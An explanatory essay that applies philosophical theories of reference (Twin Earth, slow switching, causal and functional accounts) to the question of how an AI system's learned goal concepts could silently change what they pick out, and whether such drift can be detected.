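# Detecting unnoticed changes in what an AI system's goal concepts refer to

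## What it means for a goal concept to change its referent

Many artificial intelligence (AI) systems pursue objectives that depend on concepts learned from examples, such as "aluminium" or "patient with cancer". A goal concept is a learned concept that determines what the system pursues, and its referent is whatever the concept picks out. The referent can change while the wording of the objective and every internal measure of success stay the same. The system then pursues something else just as effectively. This change can be called "referent drift", and it is silent when nothing the system monitors detects it. Philosophers have argued about the human counterpart since the 1970s. Engineers encounter parts of the problem whenever a network or the data fed to it change.

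Suppose a recycling plant runs a robot whose objective is to maximise the aluminium it recovers. A neural network scores each item on the belt using sensor scans, without a chemical test, and the robot keeps items that score high enough as aluminium. On an ordinary day it keeps 400 items, of which 392 (98%) are aluminium and eight are lacquered steel lids. Then a supplier introduces containers made from an alloy of other metals that the sensors can't distinguish from aluminium. The robot still keeps 400 items a day and counts them all as aluminium, but now only 360 (90%) are aluminium, while eight are lids and 32 are the alloy. Aluminium recovery has fallen by about 8% with no change in the robot's records.

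On the first day of the new deliveries, the robot's concept of aluminium has not changed. Explaining why requires some terminology.

### Concepts, encodings and world models

A neural network turns each input into long lists of numbers, its activations, layer by layer. Engineers teach the robot's network to recognise aluminium by showing it labelled examples rather than writing it a rule. Training adjusts the network until the activations for aluminium separate from those for everything else. The learned concept is whatever inside the network does this sorting. Under a test that *FastCAV* (2025) adopts from earlier work, a network has learned a concept at a given layer if a simple classifier can separate the activations for a set of example images from those for random images. Researchers treat the direction perpendicular to the boundary between the two groups as the concept's location in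 the network.

A concept's encoding is its physical form inside the network. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) gives the usual reason for looking at directions rather than single neurons, which is that there are typically more concepts than neurons, so each concept presumably occupies a combination of neurons. A single direction may still be too simple. Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Conceptors in Neural-Activation Spaces*, represent a concept as a graded collection of directions, which depends on the contrast the researcher chooses. Someone who fits "aluminium" against "steel" may therefore find a different encoding from someone who fits it against the absence of aluminium, even in the same network.

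The referent, by contrast, is on the conveyor belt. Logicians have an older word for it, "extension", which Putnam (1975), in *The meaning of 'meaning'*, explained as the set of things a term is true of. He added that this idea is a severe idealisation, because most words have borderline cases. Metals have them too (most commercial "aluminium" contains a little of something else), but the example needs only clear cases. The referent is not simply whatever the robot keeps, because then the eight steel lids would count as aluminium and the robot could never make a mistake.

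The robot's objective depends on its learned concept of aluminium. Let f(x) be the activations that item x produces, w the aluminium direction, and τ a cut-off. The robot keeps x when w · f(x) ≥ τ, and its score for the day is the number of items that pass. The designers wanted it to keep aluminium, but its score depends on whether items are aluminium only through w and f.

Working robots already have goals of roughly this form. *RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026) gives a robot its task as a single picture of the desired end state. An encoder network, which is no longer being trained, turns the picture into a list of features z_g. A second network predicts the features ẑ that each candidate sequence of actions would produce, and the planner searches for the sequence that minimises ‖ẑ − z_g‖₁, the summed absolute difference between the two lists. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) had already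 defined the goal as a distance between predicted and desired representations. The match with the recycling robot is imperfect, because a picture specifies one scene whereas "aluminium" names a kind of material. In both cases, though, the objective depends on the world only through a learned encoding.

The predicting network in such a system is a world model, an internal model of how the environment behaves that lets the system predict the results of its actions before taking them. The kinds of thing a world model recognises are its ontology, which for the recycling robot might be cans, foil, steel, film and glass. *What Does It Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) uses a weaker definition, requiring only that the network's activations map in some simple way onto a simplified state of the world. The network need not simulate anything. The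 paper's example is a robot vacuum cleaner whose activations contain its position on a floor plan. Under either definition, a world model leaves out much of the world. The survey *World Models* (2026) makes this part of its definition, under which the model must represent what is sufficient for useful prediction and control, and no more. So if aluminium and the alloy behave alike on the belt and in the gripper, it seems that a good world model may not distinguish them.

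### Twin Earth

Something must make the robot's encoding refer to aluminium and not to anything that merely looks like it. Putnam argued that people's inner states cannot by themselves determine what their words refer to.

Putnam introduced the Twin Earth argument in *Meaning and Reference* (1973). He imagines a planet just like ours except that the liquid in its rivers and taps is a different compound, XYZ. People there call it "water", and under ordinary conditions nobody can tell it from our water. In 1750, before chemists on either planet could analyse the liquid, Oscar on Earth and his double on Twin Earth match in every belief, feeling and inner monologue about what each calls "water". Yet Oscar's word refers to H₂O, while his double's refers to XYZ. Inner state alone therefore does not determine a word's extension, the set of things it refers to.

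Putnam defends the verdict about 1750 by appealing to what speakers intend. A speaker who points to a glass and says "this is water" intends the word to apply to whatever is the same liquid as the stuff in the glass. Scientists have to find out which samples are the same liquid, and that may take generations. So an Englishman of 1750 who came across XYZ and called it "water" would have been mistaken. When his successors learned to tell XYZ from water, they corrected the mistake without changing the word's meaning.

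Philosophers soon extended the argument from words to thoughts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism and Self-Knowledge* (2013) defines the resulting thesis, externalism, as the view that the environment partly determines the content of a thought. It gives the example of "chicory" and "endive", whose meanings are swapped between American and British English. An American and a Briton who know nothing about either plant may be alike inside in every relevant way and still use the same word to refer to different plants. The entry lists many philosophers who reject externalism, and others who accept it but add a "narrow" kind of content that does not depend on the environment. *Externalism without Essentialism* argues that Putnam's verdict about Twin Earth requires a belief in essences from which he later distanced himself. *Making AI Intelligible* (Cappelen and Dever, 2021)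 defends an externalist account for machines in which labelled training examples largely determine what a system's concepts refer to, though rival theories of reference would emphasize other factors.

Putnam imagined that only an expert can tell aluminium pans from molybdenum ones, that molybdenum is as common on Twin Earth as aluminium is on Earth, and that the two planets have switched the names of the metals. An ordinary Earthling's word "aluminum" then refers to aluminium and his Twin Earth double's refers to molybdenum, although neither could tell the pans apart. The recycling robot is like the ordinary speaker, because its sensors cannot distinguish between two metals.

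Putnam, however, compares two speakers in two places, whereas the plant has one robot at two times, and nobody there has switched any names. Metallurgists on both of Putnam's planets could also easily tell the metals apart, and ordinary speakers defer to them, an arrangement he called the division of linguistic labour. The plant could send samples to a laboratory, but the robot never consults one. It is therefore much less clear that a laboratory's expertise helps determine what the robot's concept refers to than it is for a person who says "aluminium" and means what the experts mean.

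On the first day of the alloy, the robot is like the Englishman of 1750 meeting XYZ. Its concept still refers to aluminium, but the robot applies it to 32 things outside that referent, so the drop from 98% to 90% is a rise in errors. This is misapplication; any referent drift would happen later.

### Four changes that look alike

Misapplication does not change the concept, the objective or the network. Four real changes are harder to tell apart, because any of them can accompany a change in what the robot keeps, and some can occur without one. The division below is a working proposal, not an established taxonomy.

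The robot may acquire a new belief about aluminium, where "belief" means only a stored expectation that feeds the system's predictions. Suppose the network learns from new, correctly labelled examples that aluminium cans sometimes have a matt black coating. The robot starts to keep black cans that it used to leave on the belt, and its count goes up, but it still pursues the same metal. Similarly, the chemists who worked out the composition of water learned something new about the same substance.

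The robot may get a new goal. For example, if copper prices rise, the plant manager might rewrite the objective so that the robot recovers copper instead of aluminium. The robot keeps its concept of aluminium, which still refers to aluminium, but no longer acts on it. Anyone who reads the objective can see that the goal has changed.

A concept's encoding can change while its referent stays the same. Suppose engineers retrain the network on the same, correctly labelled examples, and the aluminium direction w changes but still picks out the same items. The concept still refers to the same metal, so this is representation drift without referent drift. It can still cause alarm because engineers often read a concept from a network with a probe, which Li and colleagues describe as a simple function, typically linear, that learns to use the activations to predict something humans can interpret.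 A probe fitted to the old network may give meaningless output on the new one even though the goal hasn't changed. If externalism is right, the referent can also change while w stays the same.

Finally, the concept may get a new referent. Suppose that every month the plant retrains the network on the items the robot kept the month before, with the label "aluminium" on all of them, and that no one tests the metal. From the first month, 32 in every 400 of these examples are the alloy. After some years of this, fewer and fewer people would insist that the concept is about aluminium and the robot keeps getting the alloy wrong. It starts to look more natural to say that the concept picks out aluminium or the alloy. On that description the robot gets 392 of its 400 items right and its accuracy is back at 98%, in a job nobody gave it. (Why do the steel lids, which are also among the examples, not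 join the referent? Perhaps because the network rejects nearly all such lids and lets a few slip through, while it keeps every piece of the alloy. But where error stops and a wider referent begins is exactly what theories of reference dispute.)

Cappelen and Dever describe a loan-scoring system whose errors can also be counted in two ways. A bank first trains it to predict which borrowers will default. Later the programmer changes the feedback so that the system learns from the money each decision costs. It may now get worse at predicting plain defaults. That means it makes more mistakes if its "yes" still means "safe from default", but not if "yes" has come to mean "safe from costly default". Unlike the recycling plant, the bank's programmer changed the feedback on purpose, but the same point about errors applies. An error rate depends on what the system's output is taken to refer to, so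 a falling or steady error rate cannot by itself show that the referent has stayed the same.

Adopting a new goal and changing the referent of an existing one can produce identical behaviour. A manager who decided to collect the alloy as well would end up with the same 400 items in the same bin. But that manager would have had to rewrite the objective, whereas a change of referent leaves its wording intact.

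### Three routes to a new referent

The world can change, the network can change, or the system's world model can undergo revision. "Silent" means something slightly different on each route.

*The world changes* when the supplier ships the alloy and nobody touches the robot. The sensor readings, the network's confidence and the daily count all keep their usual values. Notation that Li and colleagues introduced for another purpose helps explain why. Let α be the observation function, which turns a state of the world into sensor input. If an aluminium can a and an alloy can b look exactly alike, then α(a) = α(b), so f(α(a)) = f(α(b)) for any function f. A larger network therefore could not tell the two cans apart, and neither could a monitor that reads the network's activations for the item. Whether the stream of items as a whole reveals the change is a statistical question. At first, the robot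 misapplies its concept to the alloy cans. The concept acquires a new referent without retraining only if long exposure is enough, as it supposedly is in slow switching, the thought experiment in which someone unknowingly moves to a look-alike environment and her concepts gradually come to refer to the things there.

*The network changes* when further training alters how it sorts. This change is inside the robot, and it is silent in the sense that the numbers people watch stay good. In the plant that retrains on its own output, the network agrees with its labels month after month because the labels are its own earlier outputs, and nothing distinguishes the weight adjustment that mattered from thousands of ordinary ones. The two routes can work together, as they did when the alloy changed what the robot was sorting and retraining made the effect last. Zholus and colleagues keep their encoder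 frozen, which prevents further training from changing how the goal is encoded but leaves the robot as exposed as any other to a change in the world.

People can also notice a change by this route without learning what kind of change it is. Cappelen and Dever imagine a cancer detector that keeps adjusting its own categories after training, until it largely disagrees with the labels it started from. It may have become better at finding cancer than the doctors who labelled the cases, it may have found a sounder medical category than "cancer", or it may be tracking a meaningless mixture of blood chemistry. Anyone who kept the old labels would notice the disagreement in all three cases, but couldn't tell from that alone which had occurred. Cappelen and Dever leave open whether the program's outputs are still about cancer.

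*The system revises its world model* when it changes its account of what kinds of thing there are. This goes further than a new belief about aluminium, since the category itself may disappear. Suppose the robot's first model sorts the belt by material and a better one sorts it by density, conductivity and magnetic response. The new model has no entry for aluminium. The objective still needs a target, so some procedure assigns it the closest match, "light, conductive, non-magnetic metal", which happens to include the alloy. The robot's camera and the items on the belt have not changed. The change goes unnoticed because the translation runs without an error message and the count continues at 400. The new model also predicts the belt better than the old one did, so the change appears as an improvement in the engineers' own measurements.

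## What fixes the referent of a learned concept

A detector of referent drift needs a criterion for when a concept's referent has changed. Theories of reference supply such criteria, but philosophers developed most of these theories for people and their words. Philosophers also disagree about the cases that would most worry the operators of a recycling plant.

### Four criteria

In Saul Kripke's causal theory of names, a name begins with a baptism, in which someone gives it to a thing, and then passes from speaker to speaker. A person late in this chain can refer to the physicist Richard Feynman while knowing almost nothing about him. A network's past contains no baptism, so Cappelen and Dever propose that training plays that role. Engineers label examples, a scoring function penalises the network for departing from the labels, and the weights change to lower the penalty. On their proposal,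 a credit-scoring network's output is about high risk because its trainers scored it against labels for high risk. Under this account, called causal anchoring, the recycling robot's concept refers to whatever the engineers labelled "aluminium", however the robot behaves afterwards.

Other philosophers, including Ruth Millikan and Fred Dretske, explain content by function, and function by a history of selection. Hearts are for pumping blood because animals whose hearts pumped it well left more descendants. In the same way, a cat can represent birds because cats that could ate better and had more kittens. Training also selects, in a sense, since it keeps the weights that lower the penalty. The robot's aluminium direction would then refer to whatever led training to keep that direction, and later rounds of training would count as well as the original one. Cappelen and Dever leave open where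 a machine's function comes from. It might come from the designers' intentions, from whatever helps the system itself to persist, or from the joint purposes of the people and the machine.

A well-known objection to history-based theories uses Donald Davidson's Swampman, an imagined molecule-for-molecule copy of a person that forms by chance. Swampman has no evolutionary history, so a theory that requires one implies that he has no thoughts about anything. Eklund, in *AI and Alien Languages*, takes the example to show that such a theory gets some possible cases wrong, even if it is right about actual humans. Similarly, a network whose weights matched the robot's by chance would sort the belt just as well, but the function criterion implies that its output would be about nothing.

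On the inferential-role criterion, a concept's referent depends instead on what leads the system to apply the concept and what it concludes from doing so. The criterion works best for a word like "and", whose meaning seems to consist entirely of the inferences it permits. Getting from a role to a referent requires a further assumption, for example that the concept refers to whatever kind makes most of those inferences true. The robot makes few inferences about aluminium. It expects the item to be light, sets the grip accordingly and adds one to the count. These inferences also hold for the look-alike alloy, so on this criterion the alloy belonged to the referent before any of it reached the plant. Twin Earth is the standard objection to results like this.

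Under the last criterion, deference to human users, the robot's concept refers to whatever its users mean by "aluminium", and they in turn mean whatever metallurgists mean. The designers surely wanted this result, but wanting it isn't enough to produce it. Cappelen and Dever describe a stop-sign detector that signals by blinking a light. Its programmer privately decides that the light will signal giraffes instead, but doesn't change the code. If her decision were enough, the device would now be a giraffe detector, and a very inaccurate one because it still responds to stop signs. Something has to connect the users' meaning to the machine, such as the labels they supply or how they use its output.

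### The cancer detector

The four criteria give different verdicts on what the outputs of Cappelen and Dever's self-adjusting cancer detector refer to. The detector may have become better at finding cancer, or it may now be tracking a deeper medical category or a meaningless mixture of blood chemistry. Cappelen and Dever warn that no simple application of Kripke's model will settle what the outputs are now about. They do not work through the rival theories, so the verdicts below are inferences from the criteria as stated above.

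| Criterion | Better detector | Deeper category | Gone astray |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal anchoring | Cancer, provided that the labellers' intentions outweigh their mistakes | Still cancer, so the new sorting is full of errors, unless the later adjustments count as a new anchoring | Still cancer, and mostly wrong |
| Function | Cancer, and the detector does its job better | Cancer if the designers' purpose sets the function; the deeper category if usefulness to patients does | Cancer, and the detector is malfunctioning |
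| Inferential role | Cancer, if the output still leads to the same conclusions and treatments | The deeper category, once the conclusions drawn from the output change to fit it | Whatever its present inferences fit, which may be the mixture or nothing |
| Deference to users | Cancer | Cancer, until doctors adopt the new category | Cancer, and mostly wrong |

All four criteria can give the same result for the better detector. On three of them, the detector that has gone wrong still refers to cancer but misapplies the concept on a large scale. The outcome a hospital would fear most is therefore not a case of referent drift on most theories.

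The main disagreement is over the deeper category. Cappelen and Dever find it plausible that many questions of this kind have no answer in advance, and that the answer will depend on decisions speakers and their communities make as they get used to such systems. They suggest that stable habits of interpretation may exist in a hundred years. They also doubt that machines are special, since a human researcher could go on using the word "cancer" while her work developed in any of the three ways. If they are right, then in some cases even a perfect record of the network's weights, inputs and outputs would not show when the referent changed, because nobody has yet decided what would count as a change.

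### How an error becomes a new referent

On the day the alloy arrives, its 32 pieces seem to be misapplications under the anchoring, function and deference criteria. With the eight steel lids, that makes 40 errors in 400. Under the inferential-role criterion the alloy was never an error, so only the lids count. The criteria give even more different results once the plant begins monthly retraining on the robot's own output.

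If the original labels strictly fix what a concept refers to, retraining never changes the referent, and the robot goes on making 40 errors a day forever. Kripke's account seems to have this consequence. Koch, who defends a version of it, holds that once a speaker has picked up a name, it keeps its reference for her unless she forms an intention to use it differently. On this view, the referents of a network's concepts could never drift if the network forms no intentions.

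Gareth Evans thought that reference could change without anyone intending it. In his example, villagers nickname a boy "Turnip", and the boy leaves at an early age. Many years later another man settles in the village, and the older villagers think he is the boy, now grown up. At first they are mistaken when they call him Turnip. But over the years, more and more of what they associate with the name comes from the newcomer, and eventually the name refers to him. According to Evans, a name refers to the dominant causal source of the information that people associate with it. Cappelen and Dever extend the idea to machines, where the information is whatever people feed into the system.

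Evans wrote about names of individuals, but his idea can be tried on a metal. While the alloy stays at 32 items in 400, aluminium remains the dominant source and the concept still refers to it. But the supplier's deliveries might grow, so that every month alloy replaces another 32 pieces of aluminium in the daily 400. In the seventh month the robot would keep 224 pieces of alloy a day, 168 of aluminium and eight lids, making alloy the larger source if only the current month's items count. If everything the robot has kept since the first delivery counts, the alloy takes the lead only in the twelfth month. Evans also held that some information weighs more than other information, so counting items doesn't settle which source is dominant. His theory therefore dates the change only to within several months, and a different weighting would move it further.

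Alternatively, each retraining may anchor the concept again, since it too scores the network against labels. The referent then changes at a fairly definite time, the first retraining run that includes the alloy. A function criterion that counts recent selection gives about the same date, because from then on training rewards the network for accepting the alloy. If the designers' purpose sets the function, the referent never changes. On an account based on deference to users, the referent changes when the plant's staff and customers start to use the word "aluminium" for the alloy as well.

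The theories also differ on what the new referent would be. Evans's shift replaces one source with another, so the concept would refer to the alloy alone, whereas fresh anchoring would presumably make it refer to the mixture. The robot's sorting of the same 400 items in the seventh month is therefore 42% correct if the concept still refers to aluminium, 56% if it refers to the alloy, and 98% if it refers to either metal. On the last reading, the alloy items no longer count as errors, even though nobody corrected the robot and every item went into the same bin as before.

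People can also defer to the AI system. In *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, Cappelen and Dever (2024) consider a data-mining system that sorts cases by a factor that people have no word for. They suggest that people could acquire the category by introducing a new word and stipulating that it applies to whatever the system sorts into that category. This seems harmless for a new word. But suppose the plant's staff gradually come to call whatever the robot keeps "aluminium", while the robot's concept means whatever the staff mean by that word. The word and the concept would then each take their reference from the other, and nothing in the arrangement would tie either to the metal.

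### Whether there was one referent to begin with

Training may not give a concept a definite referent, which makes a later change of referent harder to describe. Cappelen and Dever imagine a programmer, Pat, who labels thousands of old loan files by whether the borrower defaulted. She mistakenly marks borrowers A, B and C as high risk, although they repaid. If the network's concept refers to what the files labelled high risk actually have in common, it refers to something like "high risk, or one of A, B and C". If it refers to what Pat meant by the label, it refers to high risk. Pat then adds some invented borrowers, labelled by her best judgement. Nothing makes those labels true or false, so it is tempting to say that the network has learned to detect people Pat would think risky.

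The scoring function is another source of indeterminacy. Suppose a borrower is high risk and the network assigns this a probability of 1%. The Brier score, which squares the gap between the probability and the truth, gives a penalty of 0.98. If the probability were 0.1%, the penalty would be 0.998, less than 2% higher. Log-loss takes the negative logarithm of the probability, so with base-10 logarithms its penalty would rise from 2 to 3, an increase of 50%. Log-loss therefore penalizes confident mistakes far more heavily. Cappelen and Dever suppose that the network is often confidently wrong about bitcoin speculators, and that the concept refers to the simplest property that fits the network's outputs with a low penalty. With the Brier score, that property might be "high risk". With log-loss, it might be "bitcoin speculator, or high risk", because every speculator has that property and the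 errors with the largest penalties disappear.

To choose between such readings, Cappelen and Dever prefer whichever theory of reference gives the people interpreting the system the most knowledge. The best reading can then depend on how many bitcoin speculators apply for loans, and on whether the bank would lend to them anyway. They argue similarly that, on Evans's theory, which source counts as dominant depends partly on what interpreters care about. A change in users' interests could therefore change a concept's referent without any change in the network or its surroundings, so monitoring the network and its surroundings would not detect the shift. Cappelen and Dever use their principle to select among theories of reference, but Eklund thinks it may simply be one more such theory, at a very general level. If so, it needs the same defence as its rivals and can't be used to decide between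 them.

The robot's original training has the same gap. Every labelled example of aluminium was also an example of "aluminium or the alloy", since no alloy was present. Jerry Fodor raised this objection to explaining content by function. If all and only the flies around a frog are small, dark, flying things, selection can't determine whether the frog's visual system represents flies or small, dark, flying things. Preferring the simplest property helps only a little. Among metals, aluminium is simpler than a mixture, but among sensor readings "whatever gives this scan" is simpler still. Nelson Goodman's invented word "grue", which Eklund discusses, applies to things that are green and observed before a certain date, or blue and not observed before then. The robot's concept might likewise have referred all along to aluminium before the first delivery and to either metal afterwards. The training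 examples don't exclude that reading, though hardly anyone would choose it, and under it the referent never changed.

### Whether such systems refer at all

Some philosophers would reject this inquiry because they think the outputs of such systems don't refer to anything. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (Hattiangadi and Schoubye, 2025) argues that words have meaning on an occasion only if someone produces them with suitable intentions, and that language models have no such intentions. In one of its examples, Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for a flying mammal and says that a bat is stuck there. It is a cricket bat, as everyone else present can see, and they naturally take her to mean the cricket bat. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think that what she said is still false, because she intended to talk about the animal.

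Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that a language model has nothing that could play the role of Sita's intention. It works with numerical codes for fragments of text, and "bat" gets the same code whichever kind of bat is meant. Training only teaches it to predict the next fragment, so any beliefs it had would be about which fragments tend to occur together. However, "bat" has a single code only when it enters the network. Later layers mix in information from the surrounding words, so its activations in a sentence about cricket differ from those in a sentence about caves. This weakens the point about codes, but it doesn't answer Hattiangadi and Schoubye's more general argument that any set of numbers has infinitely many interpretations and something has to make one of them correct.

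Externalists answer that a word's history fixes what it refers to. Mandelkern and Linzen describe Lucy, who reads on an unreliable website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, which Gödel actually proved. When she repeats the claim, she says something false about Peano, though she knows nothing else about him, because she got the name from people who use it for him. A language model also gets its words from people who use them to refer to things. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that borrowing a name also takes an intention. Kripke himself required the borrower to intend to use the name as others do, since someone who likes the sound of "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark is not talking about the emperor.

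Koch grants that language models have no mental states but argues that they can still refer. In his view, the borrower's intention matters only because it keeps later uses of a name in line with earlier ones, and training does the same for a language model by shaping it to use words as its training texts do. He adds that this depends on how engineers build the models, and that they could train a system to deviate from human usage. His argument seems to extend to systems such as the recycling robot only while people supply the labels. Once the robot trains on its own labels, training preserves the robot's own habits, even if they have changed.

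Hattiangadi and Schoubye's argument shows less about goal concepts than its conclusion suggests. It concerns words, and it explains the meaning of Sita's word by the concept behind it, which already refers to the animal. It therefore can't require an intention behind every concept without starting a regress. The robot's concept also helps control the gripper and is connected to the belt by sensors, whereas a word needs an audience to interpret it. This leaves Eklund's more modest doubt that AI systems may seem to have contents only because it is useful to treat them as if they did. If that is right, the robot's referent changed only in the sense that a different description of the robot became more convenient.

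### Tracking what the concept accepts

The plant could avoid the dispute by watching only what the robot accepts. Let A be the set of items the robot keeps and G the set of items that pass a test the designers choose, such as a laboratory measurement of aluminium content. The share of kept items that pass is |A ∩ G| / |A|, and the items wrongly left on the belt are those in G but not in A. When the alloy arrives, the share falls from 98% to 90%, whether the alloy counts as an error or as part of a new referent. This drop is visible on the first day, before the referent has drifted according to most theories. The designers can also settle borderline cases by fixing how much aluminium an item must contain.

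The items have to be pieces of metal and not scans, however, since the scans are the same before and after the first delivery.

Cappelen and Dever consider a related proposal to treat a detector's output as evidence and stop asking what it means. They object that success on the tested cases gives little assurance about new ones. A stop-sign detector responds to some complicated structural property of photographs that happened to go with stop signs in training. Two networks trained on the same data can respond to different properties and give different outputs on later cases, and changes to an image too small for a person to see can make a detector fail. They conjecture that a theory that explains when such a detector is reliable would nearly be a theory of content after all. The objection also applies to the plant's comparison, since a good score covers the tested items and supports only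 a guess about the rest. But knowing the concept's referent would not remove that difficulty, because a concept can refer to aluminium and still be applied unreliably.

The designers' standard can be mistaken, and the comparison can't reveal this. The risk is small for a metal but serious for the cancer detector, because the standard would consist of diagnoses made by the doctors whom the detector may have surpassed. A hospital that kept using those diagnoses as the standard would record each of the detector's corrections as a fault, and might retrain it until it made the doctors' mistakes again.

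## Why a change of referent cannot be noticed by introspection

Comparing the robot's choices with laboratory results takes work, and the designers' standard may itself be wrong. It would be simpler if a system could notice a change of referent by examining its own concept. Philosophers have argued about whether people can do this since 1988, when Tyler Burge described the slow-switching case. A year later Paul Boghossian used the case to argue that externalism conflicts with the ordinary view that people know what they are thinking.

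### The switch

While Oscar sleeps, someone secretly moves him from Earth to Twin Earth, where the rivers and taps contain XYZ instead of H₂O. He wakes in a room just like his own and notices nothing. *Externalism and Knowledge of Content* (Gibbons, 1996) describes what happens next in such a case. When the traveller first points to some XYZ and says "That's water", he is wrong, because his thoughts are still about H₂O. After several years of drinking XYZ and talking to people who use "water" to refer to it, he can say the same thing and be right. He now has a concept that refers to XYZ, although nothing ever felt different to him.

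Kraay (2002), in *Externalism, Memory, and Self-Knowledge*, quotes Burge's own version, in which a person goes back and forth several times, staying long enough each time to acquire the local concepts. Decades later, someone tells her about the switches and asks when they took place. She can't work it out by comparing her thoughts from the different periods.

The change also has no obvious date. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Variations on Slow Switching* describes Jane Heal's view that in the first few days Oscar would explain "water" by listing things from both planets, such as what he skated on last winter and what is in his glass now. Heal suggests that the switch happens as samples from the new surroundings become the standard for what counts as water. At the recycling plant, the training examples play a similar part, and monthly retraining replaces them.

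### The discrimination argument

Someone knows a thing "from the armchair" if she can know it without investigating her surroundings. The first argument against armchair knowledge of one's own thoughts has three steps, of which the second usually goes unstated:

1. Oscar cannot tell from the armchair whether his thought is about water or about XYZ.
2. Someone who cannot tell two possibilities apart does not know which of them is actual.
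3. So Oscar does not know from the armchair what he is thinking.

Burge accepts the first step and rejects the second. His example is a judgement of the form "I am thinking, with this very thought, that water is wet". Oscar can't make this judgement without thinking that water is wet, and that is all the judgement attributes to him, so making it is enough to make it true. The judgement and the thought inside it are both about H₂O on Earth and both about XYZ after the switch, so Oscar is right each time without needing to know any chemistry.

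Gibbons reaches a similar result with a causal account, in which a conscious thought causes a belief about itself and passes its content on to that belief. He compares this to someone searching the kitchen for water. The search is for water because a desire for water caused it, and the person doesn't have to check the desire first. Oscar's belief about his thought could get the content wrong only if the belief and the thought drew their contents from different sources, which this account rules out.

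Boghossian's narrower version of the argument requires Oscar to rule out only the relevant alternatives, meaning those that are live possibilities in his situation. If people really do get switched, thinking about XYZ is one of them. Gibbons replies with an example. Suppose you see a duck on a pond that also has lifelike decoys on it. Your belief that it is a duck is true by luck, since you would have believed the same of a decoy. But if the decoys are crude, you know that it is a duck even if you never think of decoys, because you would have recognised one. Gibbons thinks Oscar is in the second position, because if he had been thinking about XYZ, he would have correctly believed that he was.

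This may be enough for knowledge, but it doesn't help anyone detect a switch. A person who recognises a crude decoy says "decoy" and behaves differently, but Oscar's two correct beliefs lead him to say the same words and do the same things. Neither he nor a listener could therefore use them to tell which planet's liquid he has in mind.

Burge's guarantee also covers less than it first appears to. The lecture notes *Burge on 'basic self-knowledge'* (2004) set out limits that Boghossian identified. Judging that one has a lasting belief or desire, or that one is afraid, does not make it so, and judgements about the past are not self-verifying either. A goal is a lasting state, and whether one is still pursuing the same thing is partly a question about the past, so for both reasons the guarantee does not cover the question that matters for referent drift. In a second defence, which Kraay also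 quotes, Burge argues that people are entitled to rely on judgements about their own beliefs and intentions because they could not reason critically without them. But if the entitlement is the same before and after a switch, it is not evidence that no switch has occurred.

Kevin Falvey and Joseph Owens distinguished knowing the content of a thought from knowing whether two thoughts have the same content, which is called comparative knowledge of content. They argued that introspection is unlikely to provide comparative knowledge even if externalism is false. Gibbons gives the parallel case of a person who knows that one sample is water and another is H₂O without knowing that they are the same stuff. Compatibilists, who hold that externalism is consistent with armchair self-knowledge, largely accept the point. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the standard view is that externalists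 should give up armchair knowledge that distinguishes water contents from XYZ contents.

Detecting referent drift requires knowing whether a concept refers to the same thing now as it did before. An engineer doesn't need to decide whether Burge or Boghossian is right about what Oscar knows at a given moment, because both sides agree that he can't tell by introspection alone that his concept has changed.

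Another argument, first made by Michael McKinsey, supports the same conclusion. Suppose Oscar could know by introspection alone that he is thinking about water and not about XYZ. Suppose he also knew, by reflecting on Twin Earth, that nobody can think about water unless there is or has been some. He could then conclude that water exists without ever looking at any, which seems absurd. Some compatibilists deny that reflection on Twin Earth establishes the second claim, since someone might acquire the concept by theorising about H₂O molecules. Martin Davies and Crispin Wright accept both claims for the sake of argument, but argue that Oscar can reasonably accept them only if he already assumes that his surroundings contain water, so the reasoning can't give him his first grounds for believing it. A robot that reasoned from "my concept is of aluminium" to "there was aluminium in my training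 data" would be assuming what it set out to check.

### The memory argument

Oscar might hope to notice the change by remembering what he used to think. Boghossian uses his second argument, which is about memory, to conclude that Oscar did not know his own thoughts even before the switch. Let t₁ be a time before the switch, when Oscar thinks that water is wet, and let t₂ be a time long after the switch.

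1. If Oscar forgets nothing, then he knows at t₂ whatever he knew at t₁.
2. Oscar forgets nothing.
3. At t₂, Oscar does not know what he was thinking at t₁.
4. So he did not know it at t₁ either.

The conclusion is aimed at Burge, because Oscar's self-verifying judgement at t₁ was supposed to be the clearest case of self-knowledge. Each premise has its critics:

| Premise denied | Critic | Reason | Difficulty |
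|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Peter Ludlow, in his later work | Oscar loses his old concept in the switch, and with it some knowledge, but this is not forgetting | Oscar can no longer remember any of his thoughts about water |
| 1 | Anthony Brueckner | Even a correct memory is not knowledge when a switch is a live possibility | His example needs Oscar to regain the old concept by luck, after several switches |
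| 2 | Brueckner | If Oscar cannot recall his thoughts about water, he has forgotten them | A botched operation can destroy memories without the patient having "forgotten" them, as Kraay objects |
| 3 | Burge and Gibbons | Oscar keeps his old concept and still knows what he thought | He cannot tell whether he is thinking the same thing now |

Nagasawa (2005), in *Externalism and the memory argument*, argues that the argument uses "forgetting" in two senses, which fits the dispute over the first two premises. If losing a concept counts as forgetting, the second premise is false. If it doesn't, Oscar can lose knowledge without forgetting anything, and the first premise is false. Either way, the argument fails to show that Oscar never knew his own thoughts. But on these replies it fails because he has lost the old thought, so he has nothing to compare with the new one.

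Ludlow originally proposed that the surroundings in which a person remembers something help fix what the memory is about. If Oscar learned on Earth that people can drown in water, then on Twin Earth he will remember that people can drown in XYZ. Ludlow thinks memory should work this way, since XYZ is equally dangerous. Kraay objects that this makes Oscar's memories of his earlier thoughts false, because he was thinking about H₂O at the time. Ludlow later conceded that such beliefs can be literally false but maintained that they are useful. *A Defense of Presentist Externalism* (de Sá Pereira, 2016) argues that the time and place of recall fix a memory's content, and that no other version of externalism can answer Boghossian. If that is right, memories change along with the concept and will always appear to confirm that nothing has changed.

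Burge holds the opposite view, that memory normally preserves the content of the original thought. The memory's causal link to that thought fixes what it is about, so on Twin Earth Oscar still remembers thinking about H₂O. Ludlow objects that this makes a natural inference fail. Having fallen into some XYZ, Oscar thinks, "I am thinking that water is wet, and I thought so at t₁, so I have thought it at least twice." If memory preserves content, he has had two different thoughts, once each. Kraay accepts that the inference fails, but finds this no stranger than someone seeing Venus in the evening as Hesperus and in the morning as Phosphorus, and concluding that she has seen two stars.

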